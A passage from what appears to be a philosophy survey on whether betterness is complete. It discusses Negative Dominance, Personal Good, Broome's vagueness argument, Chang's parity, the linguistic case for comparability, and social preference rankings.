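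Anyone who gives up Negative Dominance still has to explain why Mira should prefer a coin toss between the prizes to keeping what she has, when she has no preference between keeping it and either prize. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) offer an explanation in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. In their example, a job applicant can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and vacation linearly should prefer the fixed package, even if they cannot rank it against either package in the gamble. They argue that Negative Dominance exhibits an "overall-ranking fetish", because it depends only on which outcomes are better overall and not on the money and time that make them better.

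The same explanation applies to the artist and the banker. Lottery 2 is better because it offers somebody a higher salary without reducing anyone's chances of anything else, even though the increase is too small to settle any comparison between whole outcomes. This seems a good reason to doubt Negative Dominance, and unlike the appeal to completed rankings, it can be used by people who think that betterness itself has gaps.

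Some defenders of incompleteness cannot reject Negative Dominance. In Caspar Hare's 2010 puzzle of opaque sweetening, one gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and another gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, but neither A nor A+ is ranked against B or B+. However the coin lands, the second gamble's prize is not better than the first's. Some philosophers conclude that one may choose the first gamble. Their principle, which compares the prizes in each state of the world, implies Negative Dominance, so they would have to reject Personal Good to keep incompleteness.

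Their principle is harder to defend than Negative Dominance, because the second gamble offers better prizes with the same chances. Francis and Gustafsson argue that we should prefer the second gamble. Negative Dominance is compatible with this preference, since A+ is better than A, so solving Hare's puzzle is not enough to refute Negative Dominance.

### Giving up Personal Good

Egalitarians have long had reasons to reject principles like Personal Good. They may prefer a coin toss that gives two people either both good lives or both poorer lives over one that always leaves one person better off than the other. Personal Good rules out that preference if the second toss gives each person even a slightly better prospect.

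This objection does not obviously apply to the artist and banker example. The only clear inequality there is the small one between a+ and a. We can remove it by leaving Lottery 2 with (a, a) and (b, b) and making one life in Lottery 1 slightly worse instead. Lottery 2 then gives both people the same kind of life however the coin lands, so an egalitarian has no special reason to deny that it is better. Tarsney and colleagues note that this version requires a modest strengthening of Small Improvements.

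One might doubt more generally that a lottery can be good for anyone. People benefit from the lives they have, and it does them no further good that their lives might have gone better. We could then keep the ordinary Pareto principle for outcomes and reject its extension to lotteries. But this doubt would be a reason to reject Personal Good even if every pair of lives were comparable, so it has no special connection with incompleteness.

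Unbounded populations give another reason to doubt that both principles are true. In the following lottery, a dash means that the people in that column do not exist.

| State | Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2 and 3 | Persons 4 to 7 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | −1 | – | – | −1 |
| Second | 2/9 | +1 | −1 each | – | −1 |
| Third | 4/27 | +1 | +1 each | −1 each | −1 |

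The pattern continues forever, with twice as many new people in each state. Anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life, yet total welfare is always −1. If we reverse the sign of everyone's welfare, anyone who exists has only a one-third chance of a good life, but total welfare is always +1. By Personal Good, the original lottery is better. But if outcomes with higher total welfare are better, Negative Dominance implies that the original lottery is not better. This conflict arises even though total welfare ranks every outcome.

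So if total welfare is what matters, at least one of the two principles has exceptions. Many other theories of value lead to the same conflict. This does not show that either principle fails for two people and one coin, but it makes rejecting one of them in that case easier to defend, and a critic of completeness needs only one exception.

The argument also runs in an odd direction, from principles about lotteries to a conclusion about how lives compare. Whether an artist's life is better than a banker's seems a more basic question than how to rank lotteries between them, so one might expect the principles about lotteries to depend on the answer. This is a reason for caution but not a refutation, since we can sometimes learn about basic facts from their consequences.

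### Whether apparent gaps are vagueness

John Broome defends completeness in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) by arguing that apparent gaps in betterness are usually cases in which it is vague which option is better.

Suppose the clinic could open for anywhere from 1 to 60 hours a week. At 1 hour the library is clearly better, and at 60 the clinic is. Somewhere in between, neither seems better, and an extra hour doesn't change that. Nobody can say exactly where this middle range starts or stops.

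Suppose the middle zone is a real gap, in which it is false that either building is better, and suppose that its upper edge is vague. Then at some point near that edge, say 40 hours, it is false that the library is better, but neither true nor false that the clinic is. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that the clinic is then better, because it is false that the library is better but not false that the clinic is. This contradicts the supposition that it is neither true nor false that the clinic is better, so a gap cannot have a vague edge. Since the edges of the middle zone plainly are vague, Broome concludes that the zone is a range of hours over which it is vague which building is better, rather than a gap.

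If he is right, many precise rankings are consistent with how we use "better", and each is complete. It may then be true that one of the two buildings is at least as good as the other, even though this is not true of the library or the clinic in particular. The small improvement argument fails because its first premise, that neither building is better, is not true; it is only vague which one is better.

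Critics such as Erik Carlson reject the collapsing principle. Suppose that one project is better than another only if it is better for both the north and the south of the town. The clinic is clearly better for the north, but whether it is better for the south is a borderline case. It is false that the library is better, because it would be worse for the north. The collapsing principle then implies that the clinic is better, and therefore that it is better for the south, even though this was a borderline case that facts about the north cannot settle. Critics of completeness often think that betterness involves several requirements in this way, so they have little reason to accept the principle.

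Ruth Chang, who proposed that options can be on a par, replies that hard choices do not feel like borderline cases. We can arbitrarily decide to call a borderline bald man bald, and nothing remains to settle, but if Patricia tosses a coin to choose a career, she may reasonably feel that an important question is still open. However, an arbitrary decision would be just as unsatisfying in some borderline cases that matter a great deal, such as whether a patient is competent to refuse treatment. The difference Chang describes may therefore lie in how much is at stake.

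Appealing to vagueness also does little to answer Goodman and Lederman's argument from impartiality. Every complete ranking of their infinite populations would violate one of the argument's premises, however we made "better" precise.

### The grammar of "better"

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue in *The Case for Comparability* (2023) that completeness is part of how comparative words such as "better", "taller" and "happier" work. On their view, either one of two things is better or they are equally good, provided that each is at least as good as itself. The condition excludes things to which the word does not apply, such as numbers in the case of "happier". Their main evidence is that certain everyday inferences seem valid but would not be if this principle failed.

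An inference of this kind goes from "the library is good and the clinic is not" to "the library is better than the clinic". This seemingly trivial inference creates a problem in the case of the library and the two clinics. Suppose the improved clinic just meets the standard for a good project and the original clinic just misses it.

- If the library meets the standard, it is good and the original clinic is not, so the library is better than the original clinic.
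- If the library does not meet the standard, the improved clinic is good and the library is not, so the improved clinic is better than the library.

Either way, the library is comparable with one of the clinics, although we supposed that it was comparable with neither.

The argument assumes that the library either meets the standard or does not. Some philosophers deny this for vague words, but giving up the law of excluded middle is a large change to logic just to block this argument. A better reply is to question the inference. It works for "tall", because height is a single scale, but it fails for "passed the exam" if passing means getting at least half marks on every paper. A candidate with 51 on all three papers has passed, and one with 95, 95 and 49 has not, but few people would conclude that the first did better. The dispute is then about whether "good" works more like "tall" or more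 like "passed". The inference sounds right in ordinary conversation partly because we usually have a single scale in mind.

Even if Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl are right about English, a planner can still use a relation like Sen's, which ranks two options only when all reasonable weighings agree. No fact about the word "better" could make that relation complete. The linguistic argument would show that the planner should not call the relation "at least as good as", but it would not give the planner a reason to rank the library above or below the clinic.

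### Records, procedures and judgements of betterness

If a social preference is a record of what a society chooses, none of these arguments applies to it, because a society can choose the worse of two options.

The arguments also do not apply if a social preference is the result of a voting procedure. Suppose a new school would cost each of two neighbourhoods 1 unit in taxes and bring a benefit of 4 to whichever gets it. Both would vote to build it and choose the location by coin toss, since each expects to gain 1. But neither location has unanimous support over building no school, because the losing neighbourhood would be worse off. The unanimity rule therefore ranks the lottery above building no school but does not rank either of the lottery's outcomes against building no school, contrary to Negative Dominance. This is not a flaw in the rule, since people often agree to draw lots because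 they cannot agree on a winner.

Broome's argument also cannot show that the unanimity rule has no gaps. When nobody is indifferent, the gaps have sharp edges, because a pair becomes unranked as soon as one voter disagrees with the rest. And people writing a constitution may use "socially preferred" as a technical term, whatever the grammar of "better" requires.

The arguments bear directly on an official who judges which of two states is better for society. If the dominance argument succeeds, one state is always at least as good as the other, though the official may have no way to find out which. A council that cannot rank the library and the clinic then has some reason to keep investigating if there is a hidden fact about which building is better. If the comparison is vague, however, the councillors could learn everything about both buildings and still not find such a fact.
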